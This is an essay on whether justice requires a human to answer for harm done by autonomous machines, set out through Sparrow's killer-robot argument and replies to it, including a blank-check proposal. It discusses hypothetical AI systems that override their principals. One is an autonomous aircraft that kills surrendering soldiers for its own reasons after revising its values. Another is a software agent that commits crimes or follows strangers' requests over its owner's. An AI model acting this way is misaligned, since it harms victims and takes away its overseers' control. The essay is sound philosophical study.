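# Whether justice requires a human to answer for harm done by autonomous systems

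## The question and the terms it needs

Machines that select their own actions can harm people in ways that nobody chose or foresaw. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions of moral responsibility for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and others soon applied it to weapons, cars and medical software. The debate that followed is about whether justice requires a human to answer for such harm and, if so, who should answer and on what grounds.

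*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) gives a well-known example. An uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled their wish to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the machine acts with full knowledge of the situation and for reasons, though bad ones, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or means to frighten the troops looking on. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. Sparrow considers whether the machine, its programmers or the officer who sent it out could answer for the bombing. He concludes that none of them fairly can, so armies should not use such weapons.

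### Two senses of "in the loop"

A common response to cases like this is to insist on a human in the loop, a phrase with two meanings. In the control sense, a person approves, supervises or can stop the machine's actions while it runs. Sparrow has this sense in mind when he discusses a rule that a human operator must approve every decision to open fire. In the answering sense, a person answers for the machine's actions, whether or not that person controls them. The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens (2023) use this sense in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, where they write of keeping a human in the "answerability loop".

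A four-year-old holding the remote control for a robot mower can stop the machine at any moment, and to that extent controls it, but nobody would ask the child to answer for damage to a neighbour's roses. People can also have to answer for things they don't control. Champagne and Tonkens point out that parents sometimes vouch for a grown child's mortgage. If the payments stop, the parent must deal with the bank, despite having had no say in whether the child paid.

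It is easy to confuse having a human in control of a system with having a human who should answer for its harm. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) argues that a nominal supervisor does not close a responsibility gap. Effective oversight requires the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. An operator who lacks these but sits nearest the machine may still be blamed for failures that designers and managers helped to produce. Longo uses Elish's term for this position, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Sparrow raises a related worry about fighter pilots, who may make the final decision to fire but depend entirely on a computer to mark objects on a screen as friend or foe. If the marks are wrong, it is unclear that the pilot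 should answer for the deaths, even though the pilot controlled the decision to fire.

### Causing a harm, answering for it, and deserving blame

"Responsible" is also ambiguous. Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they brought it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may well not be to blame for it. Machines can also be causally responsible, and nobody in this debate denies that the aircraft caused the deaths.

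Answerability is the obligation to explain a harm, and to respond for it, to those entitled to ask. A surgeon whose patient dies during an operation owes the family an account of what happened. If the account shows that the surgeon did everything properly, the surgeon has answered and the family has no grounds for blame. Liability to blame or punishment goes further than answerability, since a liable person is a fitting target of resentment, censure or a sentence. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that compares the two fields, also separates answerability from liability, and holds that whoever calls a person to answer must be ready to listen to the answer. Sparrow defines a morally responsible person as a fitting target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment, so his account has no category for a person who must answer but deserves no blame.

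A separate dispute in moral philosophy uses some of the same words. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that a full theory of responsibility needs three conceptions of it. On this account, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns their judgments about what there is reason to do, and accountability concerns their regard for others. Smith (2012) replied, in a paper with the same main title, that answerability is the only kind of responsibility.

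Both of them tie answerability to a person's own judgments. For Smith, a person is answerable for something if they can in principle be asked to justify it. It makes sense to ask people to justify their contempt for others, but not their height. Taken strictly, this makes it hard to say that a human should answer for a machine. The officer can be asked to justify launching the aircraft, but the decision to bomb the column did not reflect the officer's judgment, so a demand to justify it seems misdirected. The debate about machines therefore needs a wider sense of answerability, in which a person can owe an explanation and a response for an event that did not result from their judgment. Champagne and Tonkens extend the word in another way, to a person who is not yet to blame but becomes a proper target of blame if the machine does wrong.

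### The control and knowledge conditions

The same encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out the two conditions that philosophers usually place on praise and blame. Each is necessary, and together they are sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough control or freedom in acting, which for a harm means that they could influence the outcome. The knowledge (or epistemic) condition concerns what the person knew or was in a position to know, which for a harm means whether they could foresee what would happen. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a cook who uses a jar that the supplier mislabelled lacks knowledge. Neither excuse works for people who caused their own lack of control or knowledge, such as a driver who ignored warning lights for a year.

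The officer in Sparrow's example controlled the launch but not the choice of target. Matthias based his original definition of the gap on this kind of failure. In the wording quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (2025), the gap arises because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. Whether the officer meets the knowledge condition is harder to judge, because it depends on how specific the foresight has to be. The officer could not have predicted this particular bombing, but any officer would know that a machine that selects its own targets might select badly. Champagne and Tonkens think that knowing a machine *could* do harm is enough to make blame relevant, even when nobody could know that it would. A critic can reply that almost every action carries some risk of that kind. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls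 the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two concepts, one for epistemic gaps and one for what it calls control misalignments.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls responsibility retrospective when others judge a person for past actions, for instance by blame or punishment, and prospective when it consists of the duties that come with a role. A lifeguard has a prospective responsibility to watch the pool and, if a swimmer drowns, may bear retrospective responsibility for the death. Writers on autonomous machines use "prospective" a little differently, for responsibility that someone takes on before the harm is known. A pool owner would take on this kind of responsibility if she announced on opening day that she would answer for any drowning, whoever was on duty. Champagne and Tonkens propose something similar for machines under the name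 "blank check".

### What justice may demand

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes how victims of a serious harm, and the society around them, want to understand what happened and why, and to know whether anyone acted wrongly. If someone did, without justification or excuse, people want to see condemnation, a sanction or even punishment. Victims also have an interest in symbolic or material compensation. "Justice" can therefore mean punishment for the wrongdoer, repair for the victim, an explanation for those affected, or the community's public condemnation of the act.

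An insurer or a public fund can pay for repair even if no one did wrong. An explanation requires someone who can find out how the machine worked and what instructions it had, and an investigator with the technical records may do that better than the officer in charge. Public condemnation requires a body with the authority to speak for the community. A court of inquiry could declare the bombing an atrocity without a defendant, though some would find it hollow to condemn the act without condemning anyone for it. Punishment has the most demanding requirement, a particular person whom it is fair to punish.

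Writers on the subject do not always say which of these they mean. Sparrow says that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what their reasons were, which is mostly a claim to an explanation. He is also concerned with punishment, warning that prosecutions for war crimes would become pointless if nobody could identify those responsible. Champagne and Tonkens consider a purely restitutive approach, on which payment to the victim settles the matter, and judge that it would bypass justice. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), a study of how people blame artificial agents, uses the more specific terms punishment gap, liability gap and retribution gap, and the concern is that victims will not feel that justice has been done. That feeling matters, but it is evidence of what victims expect, and their expectations can be mistaken.

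The claim that justice requires a human to answer is stronger or weaker depending on what "justice" means. If it means repair, the claim looks false, because a fund can pay compensation. If it means punishment, the claim calls for a guilty person in a case where we have assumed nobody is guilty. Explanation and condemnation fall somewhere between these, and what they require is less obvious.

### Four gaps

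Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is really a set of at least four connected problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can legitimately blame for the harm | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to those who ask | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why an AI system led her to a diagnosis |
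| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | A government that bases decisions on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | People aware, able and motivated enough to prevent harm | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

Matthias and Sparrow were writing about the first. One kind of gap can close while another stays open. For example, the officer might give the relatives a full and honest account of the decision to launch and still not be to blame for the bombing. Gaps also arise without machines that learn. Bureaucracies and corporations have long produced them through what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that AI creates new versions of this problem and adds technical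 opacity to it.

Better records could narrow some of the gaps. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a system for groups of interacting AI agents that is meant to address the culpability and public accountability gaps. The system combines certificates of the authority a human has delegated to an agent, logs of what the agents did, and a method for working out afterwards which conduct caused the harm. Such evidence would help an inquiry, but it would establish only causal responsibility. Someone would still have to show that the person to whom the harm was traced had the control and knowledge that blame requires.

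### What "autonomous" means

In a weak sense, a weapon is autonomous if it can act without immediate human control, as a missile does when it finds its own way to a target after launch. Sparrow thinks such weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. His argument, like the wider philosophical debate, concerns a stronger sense, in which an agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends. In the fullest case, the agent has in some way chosen those ends by reasoning from its own experience. Such a machine would act on reasons that depend on internal states it could itself form and revise, so its behaviour would be unpredictable in important circumstances, but not random.

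Champagne and Tonkens define autonomy very strictly. They say that if anyone can connect a robot's specific act to a specific person, the robot was not truly autonomous, and existing ways of dealing with tools are enough. They add that the hard case requires a machine that is unfeeling as well as autonomous, since a machine that could suffer might be a proper object of punishment. Their strict definition guarantees a responsibility gap wherever it applies, but leaves open whether any real machine will ever meet it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to shift the focus away from "autonomous systems" altogether because, they argue, machine autonomy is a disputed concept and distracts from problems that arise without it.

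The AI agents in use in 2026 fit the weak sense better than the strong one. A person or a company gives the agent a goal and access to tools, and the agent works out the steps, some of which may surprise whoever started it. The agent does not choose its own ends, and one can still ask who delegated the task, what limits they set and whether they kept watch. The more pressing difficulty may be finding anyone to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that when ordinary tools such as cars and guns cause harm, people usually hold the operator responsible, and sometimes the manufacturer if the tool departs from its specification. The same paper warns that AI agents deployed at scale could produce a great deal of activity with no responsible entity behind it. A victim of such an agent may be unable to find its owner. In Sparrow's example, by contrast, everybody knows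 which officer gave the order, and the dispute is over whether it would be fair to make that officer answer for what the aircraft then did.

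## The argument that no one can justly answer for an autonomous machine

People usually hold whoever controls a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this practice breaks down for machines that learn, because nobody has enough control over what they do. Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons rests on a similar argument. Most of the later debate is about whether the people who build and deploy such machines still have enough control to answer for the harm.

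### How learning moves control away from the maker

On Matthias's account, a manufacturer transfers control of a machine to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do in normal use. By starting the machine as the manual directs, the operator signals that she accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly answers for the fire, but if the candle explodes the manufacturer answers, because no user expects a candle to explode. In some cases nobody answers for the loss. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the cost.

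Suppose the vehicle also learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers around ground that looks difficult. If it then drives into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no such command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the decision depended on experience the vehicle gathered after it reached Mars.

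Matthias traces this loss of control through successive kinds of programming. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect them all, so each error is the programmer's own. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, the programmer no longer dictates the order of the steps but can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only try inputs and observe the outputs. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, the learning may continue after the system is in use. Matthias gives the example of lifts in a tall building, which have to adapt when a week-long conference fills one floor. Such a system can't learn without making mistakes, so its maker has to permit them. Because the system keeps changing, the results of last month's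 test may no longer be accurate. Its behaviour depends on the people and places it encounters as well as on its original program.

Matthias argues that because responsibility requires control, it is unjust to hold the maker responsible for what such a machine later does. He adds in a footnote that the maker's ability to predict how often errors will occur doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee against errors.

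This conclusion is hasty. A manufacturer can't use the figure to predict which passenger will be stranded, but it is very relevant to whether he should sell the lift. Matthias partly concedes this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without advertising their dangers. His argument removes the reason for holding the manufacturer responsible for a particular mistake, but the manufacturer may still have to answer for installing a machine that makes mistakes at that rate.

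*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) counts Matthias among the "fatalists", who think the gap is irresolvable. His paper is less pessimistic. He says that traditional concepts of responsibility can't bridge the gap, but he calls for another solution in moral practice and legislation. He considers it unrealistic to give up the machines, and he doubts that people can supervise a machine that is faster or better informed than they are.

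### Sparrow's premises

Sparrow thinks that armies, at least, should do without the machines. One can set out his argument like this:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, because they neither control nor predict what an autonomous machine will choose.
3. The commanding officer can't, because orders influence the machine's choice of target without determining it.
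4. The machine can't, because a responsible agent must be a fitting target of punishment, punishment requires suffering, and the machine can't suffer.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. So nobody can justly bear responsibility for the machine's killings, and armies may not use it.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by appealing to respect. He argues that the least we owe an enemy is for someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that without this we treat him like vermin. The requirement covers every enemy death, including lawful ones, though he stresses the deaths of civilians. The laws of war also depend on it, since a rule against attacking civilians makes sense only if we can say who attacked. Sparrow suggests that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill.

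The political theorist Michael Walzer had stated a similar principle in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977): "If there are recognizable war crimes, there must be recognizable criminals." He added that not every violation of rights in war has a guilty person we can name, because people in war have so many excuses, such as fear, coercion and ignorance. For Walzer, a theory of justice should direct us to the people from whom we can demand an accounting, and help us to judge their excuses. An inquiry that questioned the officer and accepted the officer's excuse would meet that requirement. One can also infer from Walzer's principle that, if there is no criminal, the bombing was a calamity and not a war crime.

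In reply, Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible for a death, which he regards as a regrettable failure of justice. He objects to weapons that would typically have this result. And the bombing in his example was not an accident, because the aircraft had reasons for killing the surrendering soldiers.

He excuses the programmers, unless they were negligent, on two grounds. If they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. And an autonomous machine can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. According to Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, the critics Lokhorst and van den Hoven think that developers remain responsible.

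Sparrow gives these critics some support in a note, where he says it isn't far-fetched that designers would give a weapon goals such as preserving friendly forces and attacking enemy morale, and that these goals might lead to a bombing like the one he describes. A programmer who wrote in those goals without a firm rule against killing people who surrender could have foreseen the danger. Sparrow can reply that this is just negligence. His argument needs only a case where a careful programmer included that rule and the machine later revised its values through experience.

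Armies prefer to hold the officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he finds it odd for weapons whose makers advertise them as more accurate than ordinary ones. Autonomous weapons differ from other weapons because they choose their targets. Once a machine really does so, he argues, punishing the officer would be unfair. Champagne and Tonkens think an officer could make it fair by agreeing to it beforehand. Sparrow admits that he can't explain precisely what it means for such a machine to be one that "could" attack the wrong target. This weakens his argument, because the officer is excused only if the machine's choice interrupts responsibility as another person's choice would.

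An army could lock up or destroy the machine, or dock its wages if it were paid. Sparrow thinks these measures might satisfy a desire for revenge but would count as punishment only if the machine suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter to us enough that we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it later proved innocent. He notes that retribution and deterrence seem to require suffering, while rehabilitation may not.

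The link between responsibility and suffering is open to doubt. As Himmelreich notes, some philosophers think group agents can be responsible, and a company has no feelings apart from those of its members. A defender of Sparrow could answer that a fine on a company reaches the people who own and run it, whereas Sparrow has already excused the people behind the aircraft. Sparrow adds that a machine capable of suffering would defeat its own purpose, because armies want robots so that their soldiers don't have to die, and the death of such a machine would matter too.

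### Child soldiers and the people who arm them

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them, but the children are too young to understand their actions well enough to deserve punishment. He expects that machines, for the foreseeable future, will likewise be too autonomous for anyone else to answer for them but not autonomous enough to answer for themselves. His objection doesn't depend on unreliability, since a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height.

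Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, agree that such gaps exist. Their example is the 1993 murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys. Assuming the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But they deny that child soldiers create such a gap. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them fight, and Simpson and Müller say its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings the children carried out.

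Kony's army had evil purposes, but Simpson and Müller think the verdict would hold even if its purposes had been legitimate, because it is negligent to entrust a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it. For example, an adult who hands a learner the car keys and walks away answers for any crash that follows. They conclude that commanders and politicians who send out a nearly autonomous robot likewise answer for its unjust killings.

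Sparrow's best reply is that negligence requires a machine unfit for its task and someone who should have known it was. Suppose the aircraft has passed every test and has a better record than human pilots. Simpson and Müller excuse the boys' parents because they had no warning, and neither did this officer. The officer does have more to explain, because the parents didn't send their sons out to do anything violent and the officer sent the aircraft out to kill, but that doesn't show that the officer was negligent.

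### Tolerable failure

Simpson and Müller also argue that a weapon may be permissible even if nobody is to blame for some of the deaths it causes. They start with the example of bridges, which engineers build to a required degree of reliability that Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level. If a bridge marked for five tons collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, and guarding against such a flood would have been a poor use of money, nobody is at fault for the deaths.

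Only a drug's overall record shows whether it meets its standard. The antimalarial mefloquine can cause hallucinations, but one patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug falls below that standard. The company may owe that patient compensation but may still have been right to sell the drug.

On this model, public authorities would decide how reliable a robot weapon must be, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it within the stated limits. Anyone who failed at one of these tasks would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, the weapon might still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths.

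Simpson and Müller argue that this is acceptable only if the weapon exposes civilians on the other side to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk is as low as the technology allows. They discuss whether this is fair by imagining different safety policies for a population of 20 million people. They take policies E and F from the philosopher James Lenman and add two of their own.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
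| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes one million people five times less safe than they were, for the benefit of the rest. Policy G is also unequal, yet everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think robot weapons could resemble G. The soldiers the robots replace would face no risk, and enemy civilians would face less risk than human troops pose to them. Policy H shares the benefit more fairly, but Simpson and Müller think no version of it is available for robot weapons.

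Sparrow's side can answer that Simpson and Müller accept his description and reject only his standard. They assign blame for attacks on civilians and say that enemy combatants have no complaint about being killed, whereas Sparrow wants someone to be responsible for combatants' deaths as well. Simpson and Müller reply that ideas of respect depend partly on convention, and that robots will come to seem no more insulting than artillery. But familiarity might only show that people have stopped minding, and someone has always chosen where to aim artillery.

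Simpson and Müller recognise that the comparison with bridges suits only machines whose goals the programmers have fixed, such as automated lifts. For a machine that can revise its own goals, they rely on their argument about child soldiers. So their case is stronger for the weapons that armies are likely to have soon than for the aircraft in Sparrow's example. If these nearer weapons would kill fewer villagers, an army that refused to use them, as Sparrow's standard requires, would be exposing the villagers to more danger so that there would be someone to blame for their deaths.

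### What a commander controls

Himmelreich tries to refute the argument while accepting that responsibility requires control. He says a commander controls an outcome if she could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she didn't. A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound has this control over the bombing.

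Now suppose the commander orders the weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She doesn't control whether it bombs any particular target, because in a slightly different situation the same order would have led it to a different target, or to none. But she does control a more general outcome, in which the weapon is on patrol and may or may not bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome. He compares her to a killer who operates a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but he is still obviously responsible.

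Himmelreich thinks a person can be responsible for harm without having bad intentions. For example, the head of a mountain rescue team might order a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, in which both the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team may have done nothing blameworthy, but still has to answer for taking the risk and may owe an apology. Himmelreich thinks the commander of an autonomous weapon is in a similar position. But he treats knowledge as a separate condition for responsibility, so the commander's control alone doesn't show that she is responsible.

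The general outcome covers anything that could follow from sending the weapon out, including nothing at all. Controlling it therefore amounts to controlling whether to send the weapon, and Sparrow never denied that the commander has that control. The killer comparison is of limited help, because the killer knows that somebody will be murdered whatever his machine does, while most patrols might involve no wrongful killing. The rescue case is closer, but it supports only the claim that the commander must explain and justify the risk she took. That would give the relatives of the dead someone to question, but Sparrow asks for someone it would be fair to punish.

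Others would drop the requirement of control. Some accept moral luck, the idea that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Tracing theories hold people responsible for an uncontrolled outcome if it resulted from something they did control, as when a drunk driver answers for a crash because he chose to drink. Sparrow's side can accept tracing where the earlier choice was wrong, but an officer who had good reason to send the aircraft did not choose wrongly.

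### Sharing the blame along the chain of command

If no single person is responsible enough, perhaps several people are responsible together. Himmelreich names Schulzke among those who think responsibility for autonomous weapons might be shared. Schieman develops such a view in *The Soldier's Share*. He argues that soldiers in war never act purely for their own ends, so those who kill always share responsibility with those who direct them. On his view, an autonomous weapon is a sophisticated tool and has no share of its own. He also appeals to the legal doctrine of command responsibility.

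Schieman's main example is a crime by American soldiers in Iraq. Steven Green took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record so that he could enlist. Before the murders he had talked to a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander about wanting to kill, and he had listed killing Iraqis as his only interest on a form. Schieman argues that Green's superiors share the blame because they kept him on duty despite overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to kill only legitimate targets. Commanders who deploy a machine that can't tell legitimate targets from others would fail in a similar way.

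This works well where there were warning signs. But Schieman also says that Green's own blame is more or less independent of the blame his superiors deserve. If so, removing Green from the case doesn't transfer his guilt to them. They are still guilty of ignoring the signs and leaving him on duty, but nobody is guilty of the murders. Sparrow can say the same about the aircraft. He allows that others may share some responsibility for the circumstances in which an autonomous agent acts, but he insists that the agent is in some sense the author of its acts. If everyone in the chain of command was careful, perhaps none of them is to blame.

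Schieman expects new weapons to require more foresight and competence from commanders. More wrongful killings would then count as negligence, making Sparrow's problem less common. On another view, many people are responsible when AI causes harm, so there is no responsibility gap.

### Whether there is a gap, and what would be bad about it

Tigard denies that there is a gap. *The Accountability Horizon* credits him with developing a corrective, forward-looking kind of responsibility, which would concern what people must do once harm has happened. After the bombing, for instance, the army should find out what went wrong and ground the aircraft until it has fixed the problem. Such duties can exist even if nobody is guilty, so Sparrow can accept them without giving up his argument. An army that loses a barracks to a flood has a duty to rebuild on higher ground, but that duty doesn't make anyone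 responsible for the flood.

Königs asks in the title of a 2022 paper what the problem with AI responsibility gaps is. Himmelreich defines one important kind of gap as a case where nobody is responsible for something done by an agent that can act but can't be morally responsible, although a human who did the same thing would be. He points out that this definition seems to include the actions of animals. When a crocodile kills a swimmer, few people would say that justice has failed because nobody can stand trial. So a gap can't be bad merely because nobody is responsible.

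Sparrow's best answer is that nobody sends a crocodile to kill, whereas a state that uses autonomous weapons has decided to kill people and arranged for no one to be responsible for choosing who dies. This explains why the responsibility gap might be an insult to the victims as well as a misfortune. But if the decision to send the machine makes its killings worse than a crocodile's, then the people who made that decision have something serious to answer for, which is close to Himmelreich's view. Sparrow can still insist that answering for the decision isn't the same as deserving punishment for the killing. His argument then depends on the claim that justice requires someone who deserves punishment, and some philosophers doubt that retribution should matter so much.

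### Cars, hospitals and software agents

The parts of the argument about control also apply outside war, and Matthias's examples are mostly civilian. In one, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child, though neither the parents who switched it on nor the manufacturer chose the gallop. Sparrow's requirement that someone be responsible for each death is much harder to extend to machines that are not sent out to kill, such as delivery vans, because he bases it on the respect we owe to enemies we set out to kill and on the needs of the laws of war.

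Simpson and Müller's test seems more suitable than Sparrow's for automated cars. They imagine the world of *The Wind in the Willows* with Toads as the only drivers, where the Moles and Badgers on foot face a new danger and get nothing in return. They say that someone in that world is to blame whenever a car hits a pedestrian. But pedestrians who are safer with automated cars than with human drivers benefit from the change. They would still want compensation if a car hit them, but it isn't clear that they should also insist on having someone to blame.

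Matthias describes a similar case in medicine, a program that identifies lung cancer cells and is meant for places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that it would raise more false alarms. Requiring a human expert to check every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, since these places have no such expert. A patient wrongly told she has cancer can reasonably ask for an explanation and for help with the costs. But if the only way to guarantee her someone to blame is to withdraw the program, other patients will go undiagnosed.

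Software agents are a harder case because they can do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and people expect someone to be guilty of a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent's behaviour, which may depend on several sets of instructions, on text the model generates and on other agents. An agent might therefore commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. But complete control is too high a standard, and the relevant question is whether someone had enough control over the risk. Employers, for example, sometimes have to answer for what their staff do, even though they don't have complete control over them.

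*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that people treat as their owner's responsibility but that also try to satisfy other people's requests. When such a request leads to harm, it is unclear whether the requester or someone else is at fault. An owner who knowingly left the agent open to instructions from strangers would bear some blame, even without foreseeing that request. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests developing ways to hold the AI itself accountable when nobody can find its owner. Sparrow would object that a machine that can't suffer can't be punished. That objection matters less if the aim is to stop a fraudulent agent from trading and return the money it took, since neither requires the agent to suffer.

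## The proposal that a person accept blame in advance

Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish an officer for what an autonomous machine chose to do. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree that other people can't fairly assign her the responsibility. But they think she can accept it herself before the machine is deployed, and that holding her to it then doesn't wrong her. They call this a blank check, since she agrees to answer for the harm without knowing what it will be, and everyone can see that she agreed.

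### The argument step by step

Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's premises about the programmers and the machine, and agree that someone must be responsible for every act in war. Blaming the machine would be irrational, they say, and blaming a person unconnected with its act would be unfair. Their way out is to connect a person to the act by other means:

1. Agreement can connect a person to an event that she didn't cause.
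2. Other people act unjustly if they pick someone to blame for such an event. But a person who is informed and uncoerced can justly pick herself.
3. The decision to deploy autonomous weapons rests with someone of high standing, such as a president or a general, who knows that the machines make their own decisions.
4. In return for the prestige of her office, she publicly accepts blame for whatever the machines do.
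5. So if a machine does wrong, there is someone whom it is fair to blame and punish.

The argument for the proposal begins with an analogy to language. The word "chair" doesn't resemble a chair, and the two are linked only because people agreed to use the word that way. The analogy shows that agreement can create connections, but not that it can make an officer responsible for harm done by an autonomous system. Even if we all agreed to call her "responsible", it would still be an open question whether we may put her in prison. The argument therefore depends on her consent.

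In philosophy, a normative power is the ability to change duties or permissions by communicating the intention to do so. Promising and consenting are the usual examples. A host who says "come in" permits a visitor to enter a house, which would otherwise be trespass. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, argues that taking responsibility could be another such power, though he has denied that it can make a faultless person blameworthy.

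Champagne and Tonkens mention loss of rank or office, fines and imprisonment as punishments. They admit that these may not satisfy the victims, but think some fair retribution is better than none. They would also give the signer credit for anything admirable the machine does, even if she had very little to do with it.

Champagne and Tonkens reject several proposals that would make the machine less autonomous. One group of writers wanted to build military robots that cannot disobey. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, designed a "responsibility advisor", software that tells a commander before a mission what responsibilities she takes on by deploying the robot. Champagne and Tonkens reply that Sparrow's problem concerns a machine that can reject its rules, so making the machine more obedient avoids the problem without solving it. This is a fair reply to the proposal for obedient robots. But Arkin's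 advisor could be useful to Champagne and Tonkens, since their own proposal requires the person accepting blame to know what she is signing.

They argue that if an army deploys autonomous weapons, someone can willingly and publicly accept responsibility for what follows, and that if nobody will, the weapons should not be used. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept that responsibility, and think the answers might be enough to stop the weapons' development. They do not endorse using autonomous weapons, but they reject Sparrow's view that the responsibility gap alone rules them out.

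### Patients, captains, commanders and parents

Champagne and Tonkens say the proposal isn't entirely new, because people already take on responsibility by agreement. They mention patients who give informed consent, for example to take part in medical research, and say that at least some responsibility passes to the person consenting. This is true in the sense that a volunteer who knowingly takes a trial drug that may damage her liver can't complain that the researchers wronged her if it does. But nobody blames her for the damage, and the risk she accepted was to herself. The villagers whom an autonomous aircraft might bomb haven't agreed to any risk. The volunteer's consent also wouldn't make her guilty of assault if the drug unexpectedly made her violent and she injured a stranger.

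The officer's consent may not be fully informed either, because a consent form lists only the known risks. In their later paper, Champagne and Tonkens accept that an autonomous machine might cause a type of harm that nobody has seen before, and they say that answering for such harm is part of what the officer agrees to. Unknown risks don't make her consent worthless, since the first people to take a new drug also accept side effects that no one can list. But research volunteers can usually leave a trial whenever they like, while an officer who could withdraw her consent as soon as the machine misbehaved would not have accepted blame in advance.

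The ship's captain is a better comparison. According to Champagne and Tonkens, when a captain accepts blame for the officers under her, the terms of her post allow others to blame her even if no clear causal chain links her to the officers' actions. They add that the Canadian Armed Forces assign responsibility for misconduct in this way. If a lookout fell asleep while the captain was in her cabin and the ship ran aground, the navy might well take away her command, and she could hardly object that she was not on the bridge.

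The captain, however, chose the watch rota and could train and discipline the lookout, whereas nobody can discipline a machine that has no feelings. Losing a command is also much milder than going to prison for murder, and a court would want to know what the captain did wrong before imprisoning her. The captain also shares the blame with the lookout, but when a machine causes the harm, the officer who signed bears all of it.

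Champagne and Tonkens also appeal to the military chain of command and to the Nuremberg trials, which found commanders partly responsible for what their troops did. But the legal doctrine of command responsibility applies only if the commander had effective control over the troops, knew or had reason to know about their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. A blank check is supposed to make a person responsible even when none of these conditions is met.

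According to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, international humanitarian law also requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of the weapons they use. An officer who signs for a machine because she can't foresee what it will do has not met that requirement, and her signature might even be evidence against her.

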